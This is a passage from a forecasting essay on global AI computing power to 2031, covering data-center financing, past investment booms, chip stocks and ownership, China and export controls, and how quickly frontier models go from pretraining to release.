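Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing power. Anthropic did not need to have the cash itself, its revenue has since grown about sevenfold, and each successful deal gives later lenders a record to judge. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the first on a platform meant to support more than 20 GW through 2028.

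This is good evidence about 2026 and 2027, but weaker evidence about later years. Lenders took direct exposure to Anthropic on only $4.5 billion of the TPU debt, or 13%. For the other 87%, they relied on Broadcom's guarantee. At the same price, 20 GW would cost nearly $700 billion, and it is hard to see how Broadcom could guarantee the same share of that. The investors also made these decisions during a boom.

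The study shows why a crash would take time to reach the data centers. Investors supplied the construction money for the five sites before building began. They have also committed the money for TPUs, though they release it in about 16 stages as racks arrive. A credit squeeze in 2027 would therefore hurt companies seeking new loans much more than projects like these.

### What earlier build-outs left behind

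Almost every large investment boom of the past 200 years ended in bankruptcies but also produced winners, according to *Google, Meta and the AI 'hyperscalers'* (Gerut, 2026). Three American cases show what happened to the equipment.

US utilities ordered about 250 nuclear reactors, most of them between 1965 and 1975, and canceled nearly half. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and costs ran far over budget, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. A public power agency in Washington State started five reactors, finished one and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983. Most half-built reactors became scrap or stood empty, although the owner of one in Midland, Michigan, turned it into a gas plant.

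More than 90 of the reactors that utilities finished still run, and they supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. The Clinton plant in Illinois cost over $4 billion to build and sold for about $20 million in 1999. In 2025 Meta agreed to buy its output for 20 years, starting in 2027.

The Federal Reserve compares the AI build-out with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, according to EconoTimes. New companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, partly because many people believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. Capital spending by US telecom companies peaked near $120 billion in 2000, then fell by roughly half within three years. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002, when carriers were using less than a tenth of the fiber in the ground. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing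 for $250 million. Google and others later bought unused fiber cheaply, and it carried much of the growth in online video and cloud computing.

During the gas turbine boom, developers added roughly 200 GW of gas-fired plants in the United States between 2000 and 2004, many without long-term customers. After the energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, lenders withdrew and developers canceled or postponed turbine orders. NRG and Mirant went bankrupt in 2003 and Calpine in 2005. Utilities and investment funds bought many of the plants at a discount. The most efficient type ran at about 35% of capacity in 2005, but cheap shale gas raised that to 56% by 2015, and the plants replaced a lot of coal power. Turbine makers were left with factories they didn't need, which may be one reason they now ask for deposits before they expand.

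In all three cases new orders stopped within a few years, but almost everything that had been finished stayed in use, often under an owner who had paid a fraction of the original cost. Half-built reactors were the largest physical waste. Data centers are less likely to be wasted this way because their most expensive part, the computing hardware, is installed last. In a crash, an owner with a finished building and a power connection could choose not to order the chips. The building would stand empty, but a later tenant could fill it with hardware in perhaps half a year.

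### Would anyone switch the chips off?

An owner keeps a finished chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a gigawatt of servers and their cooling costs about $800 million a year. OpenAI has reportedly agreed to pay Oracle about $13 billion a year to rent the same capacity. Rental prices could therefore fall by four-fifths and still cover the electricity and a good deal of maintenance. That rent would no longer cover the loans, so lenders would lose money and some chips would be sold, but the new owners would have every reason to keep them running, and computing power would become much cheaper.

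The comparison with fiber fails because AI chips last only four to six years, while fiber lasts for decades. Engineers also kept increasing what each strand of fiber could carry by replacing the equipment at its ends, so the unused cable of 2001 was more useful in 2010 than when it was buried. If demand for AI took ten years to catch up, as it did for some gas plants, the chips would be worthless by then. Only the buildings and power connections, about a third of Alphabet's infrastructure spending, would keep their value as fiber did.

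The age of AI chips matters less through 2031 than it seems, because sales have grown so fast that most of the world's AI chips are new. Chips bought in 2027 will be four years old in 2031 and six in 2033. Owners also often retire a chip because a newer one would do more with the same power. In a crash, they would buy fewer new chips and keep the old ones longer.

A crash would not stop new purchases of AI chips entirely. If the nine companies' capex reached $1.5 trillion in 2027 and then halved, as telecom spending did, they would still spend about $750 billion a year, well above the roughly $465 billion they spent in 2025. The world's stock of AI chips would keep growing, but much more slowly than the companies plan. It would shrink before 2031 only if the crash were far deeper than the telecom one.

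### How likely is a crash?

Pessimists can point out that the build-out needs several things to go right at once. AI revenue has to keep growing at a pace that no company of this size has sustained, and investors have to cover a gap of around $200 billion in 2027. Cheaper models could cut revenue even if people use AI more. In August the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users as cheaper tools did well, according to a summary by Willison (2026).

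Trouble at one company would also spread. The Bank of England warns that large firms can be one another's investors, customers and suppliers at the same time. If Anthropic stopped paying for its TPUs, Broadcom could owe billions just as other lenders were trying to sell chips, and the resulting low prices would increase what Broadcom owed.

Markets showed some of this strain in October 2026. *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (董) reports that investors sold CoreWeave's bonds over worries about its debt, the cost of insuring against a default by Meta or Oracle jumped, and some data center developers with investment-grade ratings had to pay up to 7.2% to borrow. On October 30, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

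Yet lenders came back within weeks. Borrowers issued $80 billion of AI-related debt in November, the most in any month of the year except June. The main borrowers are also far stronger than the telecom companies of 2000. According to Brill, hyperscaler debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. The new debt equals little more than one year of the new earnings. This ratio overstates the borrowers' strength because it leaves out the declining value of the chips, but few of the fiber companies could have matched it.

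Demand is also more visible than it was in 2001, when most fiber carried no traffic. Google's cloud revenue grew 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's Azure 48% and Amazon's AWS 39%. Microsoft spent less than planned that quarter because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. The shortages of memory, packaging and power also keep companies from building far ahead of demand.

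Spending growth will probably slow sharply, but a wave of hyperscaler bankruptcies seems unlikely before 2031. If capex kept growing 60% a year after 2027, it would approach $10 trillion in 2031, which no plausible revenue could support. Whether spending keeps growing more slowly or falls depends mostly on AI revenue in the next two years.

The hyperscalers' financial strength protects their existing data centers better than their plans to build more. A profitable company can have plenty of cash again within a few quarters by cutting capex sharply, and its shareholders may insist on it. Free cash flow is likely to be lowest in 2027, when companies also have to request grid connections and start building chip factories for use by the end of 2031. A credit squeeze that year would barely affect the computing power available in 2028, but it could reduce the maximum possible in 2031, even if lending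 recovered a year later.

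## How much computing power will exist by 2031, and who will hold it?

At the end of 2026, the world's AI chips have about as much computing power as 50 million Nvidia H100s. If companies keep their existing commitments and make no new ones, the total will reach about 130 million by the end of 2031. The fastest expansion that chip factories could support would take it to about 1.7 billion. American companies will almost certainly own most of these chips, but which developers use them can change within months.

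### How many AI chips exist now

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are sold and compares them by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second at peak. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because installation takes time. About 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

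The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in the company's accounts in July 2026.

The total stock has grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Another year of growth at that rate would take the stock from 20 million H100-equivalents to a little over 50 million at the end of 2026. The calculations below use 50 million, including 30 million sold during 2026. These figures fit other estimates reasonably well. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship about 23 million in 2026, and says Broadcom shipped 2 million in the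 form of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. But most of the underlying estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

H100-equivalents also measure only arithmetic, while running AI agents depends heavily on memory and communication between chips. By an index that includes both, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year.

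### Most of the hardware of 2031 has not been made

The share of the future chip stock that already exists depends on future sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock does too, and after three years it is about 16 times as large (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5). Today's chips would then make up about 6% of it. If sales instead stay at 30 million a year, the stock grows from 50 million to 140 million in three years, and today's chips make up 36%.

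| Sales after 2026 | Stock at end of 2029 | Share that exists today | Stock at end of 2031 | Share that exists today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold a year | 780 million | 6% | 4.9 billion | 1% |
| Stay at 30 million a year | 140 million | 36% | 200 million | 25% |

Even if sales don't grow, three-quarters of the hardware that will exist in 2031 has yet to be made. Existing factories could make nearly all of it, because at the 2026 rate they would produce 150 million H100-equivalents in five years, three times as much as the world has now. A finished factory makes future chips likely, but it doesn't determine their design or who will buy them. If every chip sold from the start of 2028 had a new feature, 60% of the 2031 stock would have it if sales stayed flat, and 97% would if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

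These shares ignore retired chips, so they overstate how much of the 2031 stock today's chips will make up. If, by the end of 2031, owners had scrapped every chip sold before 2026, today's chips would make up only 17% of the stock in the flat case.

### A floor and a ceiling

The packaging lines expected by the end of 2026 can package about 20% more wafers in 2027 than they did in 2026. If chip design doesn't improve, that gives a minimum of 36 million H100-equivalents for 2027.

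For later years, the best guides are memory contracts and payment schedules. SK hynix has signed contracts for over half of its 2028 capacity, so the floor for 2028 sales is half of 2027 sales. For 2029 and 2030, the floor is a third of 2027 sales each year, a little less than Amazon's payment schedule suggests and close to the share of revenue that Micron expects from its long-term agreements. Few contracts reach 2031, so the floor includes no sales that year.

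The ceiling assumes that sales grow 2.5-fold in 2027, which would need both more packaging lines and a large gain from Rubin. Sales then double in both 2028 and 2029 as new memory factories open, and grow 1.5-fold a year in 2030 and 2031. By then AI chips will have taken over much of the factory space that phones and PCs can spare, so growth will depend on new fabs and better designs. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that advanced logic capacity will grow about 15% a year and chip efficiency 35%, which together make about 1.5-fold.

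The table gives the results in millions of H100-equivalents, again ignoring retired chips.

| Year | Floor: sold | Floor: total at year-end | Ceiling: sold | Ceiling: total at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 36 | 86 | 75 | 125 |
| 2028 | 18 | 104 | 150 | 275 |
| 2029 | 12 | 116 | 300 | 575 |
| 2030 | 12 | 128 | 450 | 1,025 |
| 2031 | 0 | 128 | 675 | 1,700 |

The ceiling is about 1.5 times the floor in 2027, five times in 2029 and 13 times in 2031. If sales stayed flat in 2027, the world would have 80 million, slightly below the floor. That would probably happen only if companies broke contracts or left packaging lines idle.

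The ceiling of 1.7 billion H100-equivalents for 2031 is generous. Dean expected chips sold in 2027 to need 550 watts of data center power per H100-equivalent. If that falls by a fifth each year, reaching the ceiling would take more than 500 GW. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, estimates that the world's EUV lithography machines could in theory make enough AI chips between 2026 and 2031 to use 780–870 GW. AI chips would therefore have to take up around 60% of the machines' capacity. Reaching the ceiling would also require about 125 GW of new power in 2030, four times the gas turbine capacity GE Vernova plans to produce per year by then. Developers have other sources of power, but a power shortage would probably keep the true maximum well below 1.7 billion.

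### How this compares with published forecasts

Dean's forecast for AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, has so far been too low. Dean predicted 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026, compared with about 20 million and 50 million in Epoch AI's data. Dean forecast 100 million for the end of 2027, which the world will pass unless sales growth drops below about 1.7-fold.

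Europe 2031 forecasts that AI data center capacity will grow from about 30 GW in early 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. In this forecast, yearly growth slows from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold in 2031, mainly because ASML cannot make enough lithography machines. Newer chips also provide more computing power per watt. If the average across all chips triples between early 2026 and 2031, 370 GW would supply roughly 740 million H100-equivalents.

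A financial crash would lower that number, but perhaps by less than one might expect. If capex at TrendForce's nine companies fell by half in 2028, from $1.5 trillion to $750 billion, and stayed there, the total would still reach about 350 million by the end of 2031. This assumes that their purchases are typical of the world's and that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, which is the historical trend according to Epoch AI.

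Several hundred million therefore seems most likely, about 7 to 15 times today's stock. Reaching a billion would take several more years of very fast growth in spending and power supply.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic cannot keep growing this fast

In May 2026 Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that the leading developers have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. Once they hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as the world total.

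Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best available figures for the starting point, the end of 2025. They cover all the chips a developer used for research, training and inference, whether it owned or rented them.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, median | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
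| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable in one respect, because the company published the power capacity of its data centers, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. After allowing for better chips, its computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

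Josh You illustrates the consequence with two developers that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its capex every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

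The starting share he assumed is about right. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 18% of the 16 million that were probably running. All five developers in the table used 6.1 million, or 38%. If installation takes six months instead of three, the five already had about half, which leaves less room for their share to grow than he assumed.

His growth rates are less certain. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power because prices change. Better chips make each unit of computing cheaper, but rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 as supply ran short. The world total is also growing somewhat more slowly than the threefold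 rate in his example. The next table shows how much the dates depend on these rates, starting from a combined share of 18% at the end of 2025.

| Yearly growth of OpenAI and Anthropic | Yearly growth of world stock | They use half of it | They use all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | Mid-2029 | End of 2031 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 2033 | Late 2030s |

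The two companies would not run out of available computing power in this period at threefold growth, but at fourfold growth they would, probably well before the dates in the last column, because others will use some of it. Google and Meta use a lot of computing power to choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see, which is very profitable. Other customers have long-term cloud contracts, and Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI also want to grow.

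The argument holds only if the world can't make chips faster, and the evidence from 2026 suggests it can't. Capital spending grew much faster than in previous years, but sales of computing power kept growing at about the same rate. Some of the extra money went into buildings for later years, and some into higher prices for scarce parts.

OpenAI cannot sustain a fourfold growth rate until the end of 2031, because it would then need about 7 billion H100-equivalents, four times the ceiling for the entire world. The world rate it slows towards will probably be falling too. Josh You does not expect progress to stop when OpenAI's growth slows. Even constant spending adds chips every year, and companies can keep training new models on the computing power they have.

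### The companies that own the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, about a quarter of the world total, and Meta had about 10%. These five have signed most of the large contracts for chips and buildings, so they will very likely still own most of the world's AI computing power in 2028.

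However, ownership is becoming harder to trace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits technology companies with some hardware that they own jointly with outside investors, as Meta will at its Hyperion campus. Anthropic's leased TPUs belong to a company financed by outside investors.

Owning chips is also different from using them. Google assigns about half of its AI computing power to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that use its Gemini models. Google DeepMind shares the rest with Google's other products. OpenAI owns very few chips, but it probably had slightly more computing power available at the end of 2025 than DeepMind.

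### Colossus 1 changes hands

The clearest case of a data center changing users is Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis in 2024 for its own models. By May 2026, xAI had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

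Less than two years after Colossus 1 opened, xAI, a leading developer, handed over the site's computing power to a rival. The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI used at the end of 2025. The building, chips and power supply stayed where they were. SpaceX has since rented capacity to Google as well.

Such a switch is expensive. The $15 billion is more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025, and the company may be paying far above the usual price. The switch was fairly easy technically because Anthropic already ran its models on Nvidia chips, among others. A developer with software written only for Nvidia would need longer to move into a building full of TPUs or Trainium. But price and software are much smaller obstacles than a four-year wait for a grid connection, so nobody can tell from today's construction sites which developer will have the most computing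 power in 2031.

### The United States, China and everyone else

Customs records give a rough idea of where the chips are. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and the rest in other countries.

Europe 2031 puts China's share at 11.5% of the electricity that AI data centers use but only about 5% of computing power, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. The 5% figure also excludes smuggled chips, which make up much of China's total.

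Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power. It made one estimate from reports of chips disappearing from legitimate supply chains and another from the number and size of sellers inside China. The two should roughly agree, because a smuggler has to both divert a chip and resell it, and they largely overlap. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

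### What China can make itself

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. They amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The strongest, the Ascend 950, can do about half the arithmetic of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory because Chinese factories make so little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 chips use Samsung HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 chips. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

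China's own memory production should grow quickly after that, but then the chips themselves will hold Huawei back. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy EUV machines and will probably remain at 5- to 7-nanometer processes until at least 2030. Those processes fit about half as many transistors in the same area as TSMC's best. Huawei plans to compensate by putting more silicon in each package and eventually stacking circuits. It expects the first stacked Ascend in 2030, about two years after Nvidia.

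Huawei is good at connecting many weak chips into one large system, which helps, but its big data centers are still small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's total, and will have 141,000 in early 2028.

China is therefore unlikely to make a large share of the world's AI chips before 2031, so it needs foreign chips to keep its share of the world's computing power. If it had added only Huawei's chips in 2026, that share would have fallen from about 10% to 6% in one year.

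### Export controls

US export controls restrict sales to China of the best AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the machines for making advanced chips. The restrictions on machines and memory work slowly, but their effects last a long time. Even if the United States lifted these restrictions tomorrow, China would need years to build and equip new factories. The restrictions on finished chips take effect almost at once, and so does any decision to relax them.

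One such exception covers the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Nvidia can apply for licenses to sell it to China, but according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, it must show that the exports will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. That is hard to show while HBM and packaging are scarce, so the condition could block most sales or very few, depending on how strictly officials apply it.

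A large exception to the export controls would greatly increase China's computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is more than three times Huawei's output in 2026 and more than all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025, but only about a tenth of one year's world sales. American policy on finished chips may therefore affect China's share in 2031 more than China's own chip production does.

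Controls on chips also miss some of the computing power that Chinese companies use, because they can rent it in other countries.

China also published a draft list, on October 16, 2026, of 23 AI technologies whose export would need approval, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). Companies would need approval to install a restricted model abroad, but not to offer it to foreigners through a website or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Since China exports few AI chips, the list would hardly change where the world's computing power is, but Chinese companies could find it harder to build large clusters in other countries. The government can still change the list before it takes effect.

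### Could Europe or the Gulf catch up?

Europe 2031 expects the United States to have a little under 70% of AI data center power in 2031, China about 15%, Europe just over 5% and all other countries about 11%. China's share of computing power would be closer to 6 or 7% if its chips remained as inefficient relative to American ones as they are now.

Europe's capacity would grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, but its share would hardly change because other regions are building too. Announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to almost 24 GW. Both totals consist largely of announced projects, so much of this capacity may never open.

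According to the same forecast, Europe could reach 15% of the world total only if governments decided in 2026 to support more data centers, most of which would open in 2030 and 2031. Chip factories are already working close to their limits, so a larger European share would add little to the world total, and most of the extra chips would come out of the American share.

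## Which models and technical methods are already settled?

The models of 2031 are almost entirely undecided, because the data centers under construction could run almost any AI model and developers decide most of what a model is like during the last year before its release. The open-weight models that people have already downloaded and the broad type of calculation that AI chips do well are much more settled.

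### The life of a model

A developer first chooses a model's size, architecture (the way its calculations fit together) and training data. It tests these choices in experiments, which cost far more than the run that produces the finished model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. They put the share spent on final runs at 12% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% for its competitor MiniMax. The estimates are rough because they rest on assumed rental prices and chip efficiency, but they suggest that a developer can abandon a final run without losing most of its investment, because it can still use what it learned from the experiments.

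Pretraining fixes the model's size and most of its knowledge. A developer that wants a larger model usually has to start again, though it can train a smaller one on the existing model's answers. Developers can add some knowledge later. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model from August 2026, has information up to March 2026 in some fields but only up to January 2025 in others, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. The Gemini 3 family has the same January 2025 limit, so Google probably reused earlier pretraining and added newer material.

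Post-training determines most of a model's skills and behavior, and a developer can post-train the same base model many times to produce different versions. Fortune reported in 2025 that an AI governance expert feared Google would stop publishing separate evaluation results for these versions. The expert considered this dangerous because the versions can behave very differently from the base model.

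The table gives rough lengths for each stage and compares them with Gemini 4, Google's latest flagship.

| Stage | Usual length | What it mostly decides | Gemini 4 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and experiments | Months | Size, architecture, data | Before July 22 |
| Pretraining | Weeks to months | Knowledge, general ability | Under way on July 22 |
| Post-training | Weeks, then repeated after release | Skills, behavior | Early phase on September 23 |
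| Testing and internal use | Weeks, overlapping with post-training | Safeguards, whether to release | Under way on September 23 |
| Release | Days to weeks | Who can use the model | September 30 to October 13 |
| Retirement | One to two years after release | When users must switch | Still in use |

### From pretraining to release in 12 weeks

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on July 22 that the company had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4 (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). He did not say when the run began, but it may have been going for some time, since he was already pleased with the model's progress.

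On September 23 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said Gemini 4 was in early post-training. Google's engineers were already using it to write software while the company built safeguards and tested the model's safety, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌确认新一代旗舰模型Gemini 4即将推出，有望不用等到年底* (凤凰网, 2026). A week later Google gave the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google also took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. On October 13 Google opened Argon to everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

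General release came 83 days after Pichai's remarks to investors and 20 days after Kavukcuoglu said post-training was at an early stage. The safety work had to fit into roughly the same period. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse, manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by outside organizations.

Developers used to take longer to release a model after pretraining it. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in 2023. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which gives that figure, attributes today's faster releases largely to competition. Developers also have a financial reason to hurry. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that a developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors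 catch up.

After the first release, Google announced a second version in the family on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*) and a cheaper one on November 18 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

Companies also retire hosted models fairly quickly. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it from general service in January 2026, after 22 months. If Argon lasts as long, Google will retire it in August 2028. Google released Argon nearly 11 months after Gemini 3 Pro. At that pace, it would release five more generations before the end of 2031.

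### Why training runs do not last for years

A training run lasting several years would settle a model's size and architecture long in advance, but very long runs waste money because methods and chips improve during the run. Epoch AI estimates that each year, algorithms become about 3 times as efficient and chips deliver about 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Together, these gains make a dollar spent on training about 4.05 times as effective after a year's wait.

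If a developer starts training a model *T* years before a fixed finish date, it gets *T* years of computing time, but with methods and chips that are *T* years old by the end. The result is proportional to *T* ÷ 4.05^*T*, which is highest when *T* is 1 ÷ ln 4.05 years, or about 8.6 months. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be less than six months.

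Leading developers' training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI expected them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is rough because the calculation assumes smooth progress and a developer that cannot switch methods during a run. Still, even with nine months of pretraining and another three or four months for everything else, a model due at the end of 2031 would probably not start pretraining before late 2030.

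### How far ahead can outsiders see?

Outsiders can learn of a large data center years ahead, but they usually get only a few months' notice of a model, and the notice can be wrong. In May 2026 Pichai said Google's next major model would come out in June. The model, which most people expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, was still in testing in July, and Google never released it. Fortune (2026) counted three missed deadlines. OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over security issues, according to Mills. So a developer can still drop a model after training it, despite the pressure to recover its costs.

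The forecasts for Gemini 4, by contrast, were too late. After Google announced the pretraining run, FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4 to general availability?* gave a median date of June 15, 2027, and only a 10% chance of release before March 15. Google released the model five months before the March date. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) came much closer with a guess of November or December, based on past releases.

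Developers also use stronger models internally before releasing them, or never release them at all. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about 10 months. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, which it did not plan to release for months. Google's staff used Argon for some weeks before outsiders could.

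These examples suggest a typical lead of weeks to months, but outsiders cannot check its current size. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although the independent evaluator had unusually good access to Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Even the conclusions can be published months late. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15, almost four months earlier, had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Regulation may not fix this either, since Kwon and Casper (2026) found that many rules proposed or adopted in 2025 leave it unclear whether they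 cover models used only inside a company.

### Does the hardware decide the method?

Companies are buying chips for models that nobody has designed yet, so the chips could limit which designs are practical. Almost all leading models are based on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. During training, a transformer processes all the words in a passage at once, mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs and TPUs are very good at this. Older recurrent networks read one word after another, which left much of a GPU idle.

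In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its competitors. Neural networks are the best-known example. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at the parallel arithmetic it needs. The field took off around 2012, after researchers had started using graphics chips designed for video games. Hooker worried that chips specialized for today's networks would make it even harder to try something different.

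A few chips are built for only one architecture. In June 2024 the American startup Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers, so its buyers would lose most of their investment if another architecture replaced transformers. But the chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon produce in large numbers are programmable. Even the Transformer Engine in Nvidia's H100 mainly switches between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, which other neural networks can use too.

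Developers have already run other architectures on these chips. The open models listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* include RecurrentGemma, a partly recurrent model that Google trained on its TPUs, and DiffusionGemma, published in June 2026. Diffusion models refine a whole output over several steps, whereas most language models write one word after another. In its 2025 Nemotron-H models, Nvidia replaced most of the attention layers, the defining part of a transformer, with layers based on Mamba, a modern relative of the recurrent network. These models ran up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on the same kind of chip and were about as accurate.

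Mamba's history also supports Hooker, though. Its inventors, Tri Dao and Albert Gu, could replace the transformer's main component, but they had to adapt the replacement to the chips. In 2024 they redesigned Mamba to rely mainly on matrix multiplication, which made its central layer two to eight times faster.

A method that needs a completely different chip would have to wait for that chip to be developed. According to Hooker, a new chip generation takes two to three years. Google designed and deployed its first TPU unusually fast, in 15 months. A project that starts in January 2027 could therefore deliver chips between spring 2028 and the start of 2030. Even if every AI chip sold from 2030 had the new design, they would make up only 30% of the world's stock at the end of 2031 if sales stayed flat. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would make up 84%.

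Hardware therefore makes it very likely that the leading models of 2031 will still be neural networks that rely on matrix multiplication. It is a much weaker reason to expect them to be transformers. Developers' experience and software are probably a stronger reason, because a new architecture has to succeed in large, expensive tests before anyone risks a flagship model on it. But developers already use most of their research computing for experiments, so they have the capacity to look for something better. If they find it, they can use it in their next model without waiting for new data centers.

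### Nobody can recall an open-weight model

A company gives up control of a model when it publishes the model's weights, or parameters. Google's Gemma models had been downloaded more than 900 million times by July 2026, according to Pichai. Google's *Gemma 4* reports that outside developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma models by the time Gemma 4 launched in April. Download counts overstate the number of users, since automated systems often fetch the same model repeatedly, but a single surviving copy is enough to keep a model available. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 license also gives users an irrevocable right to copy and change the model.

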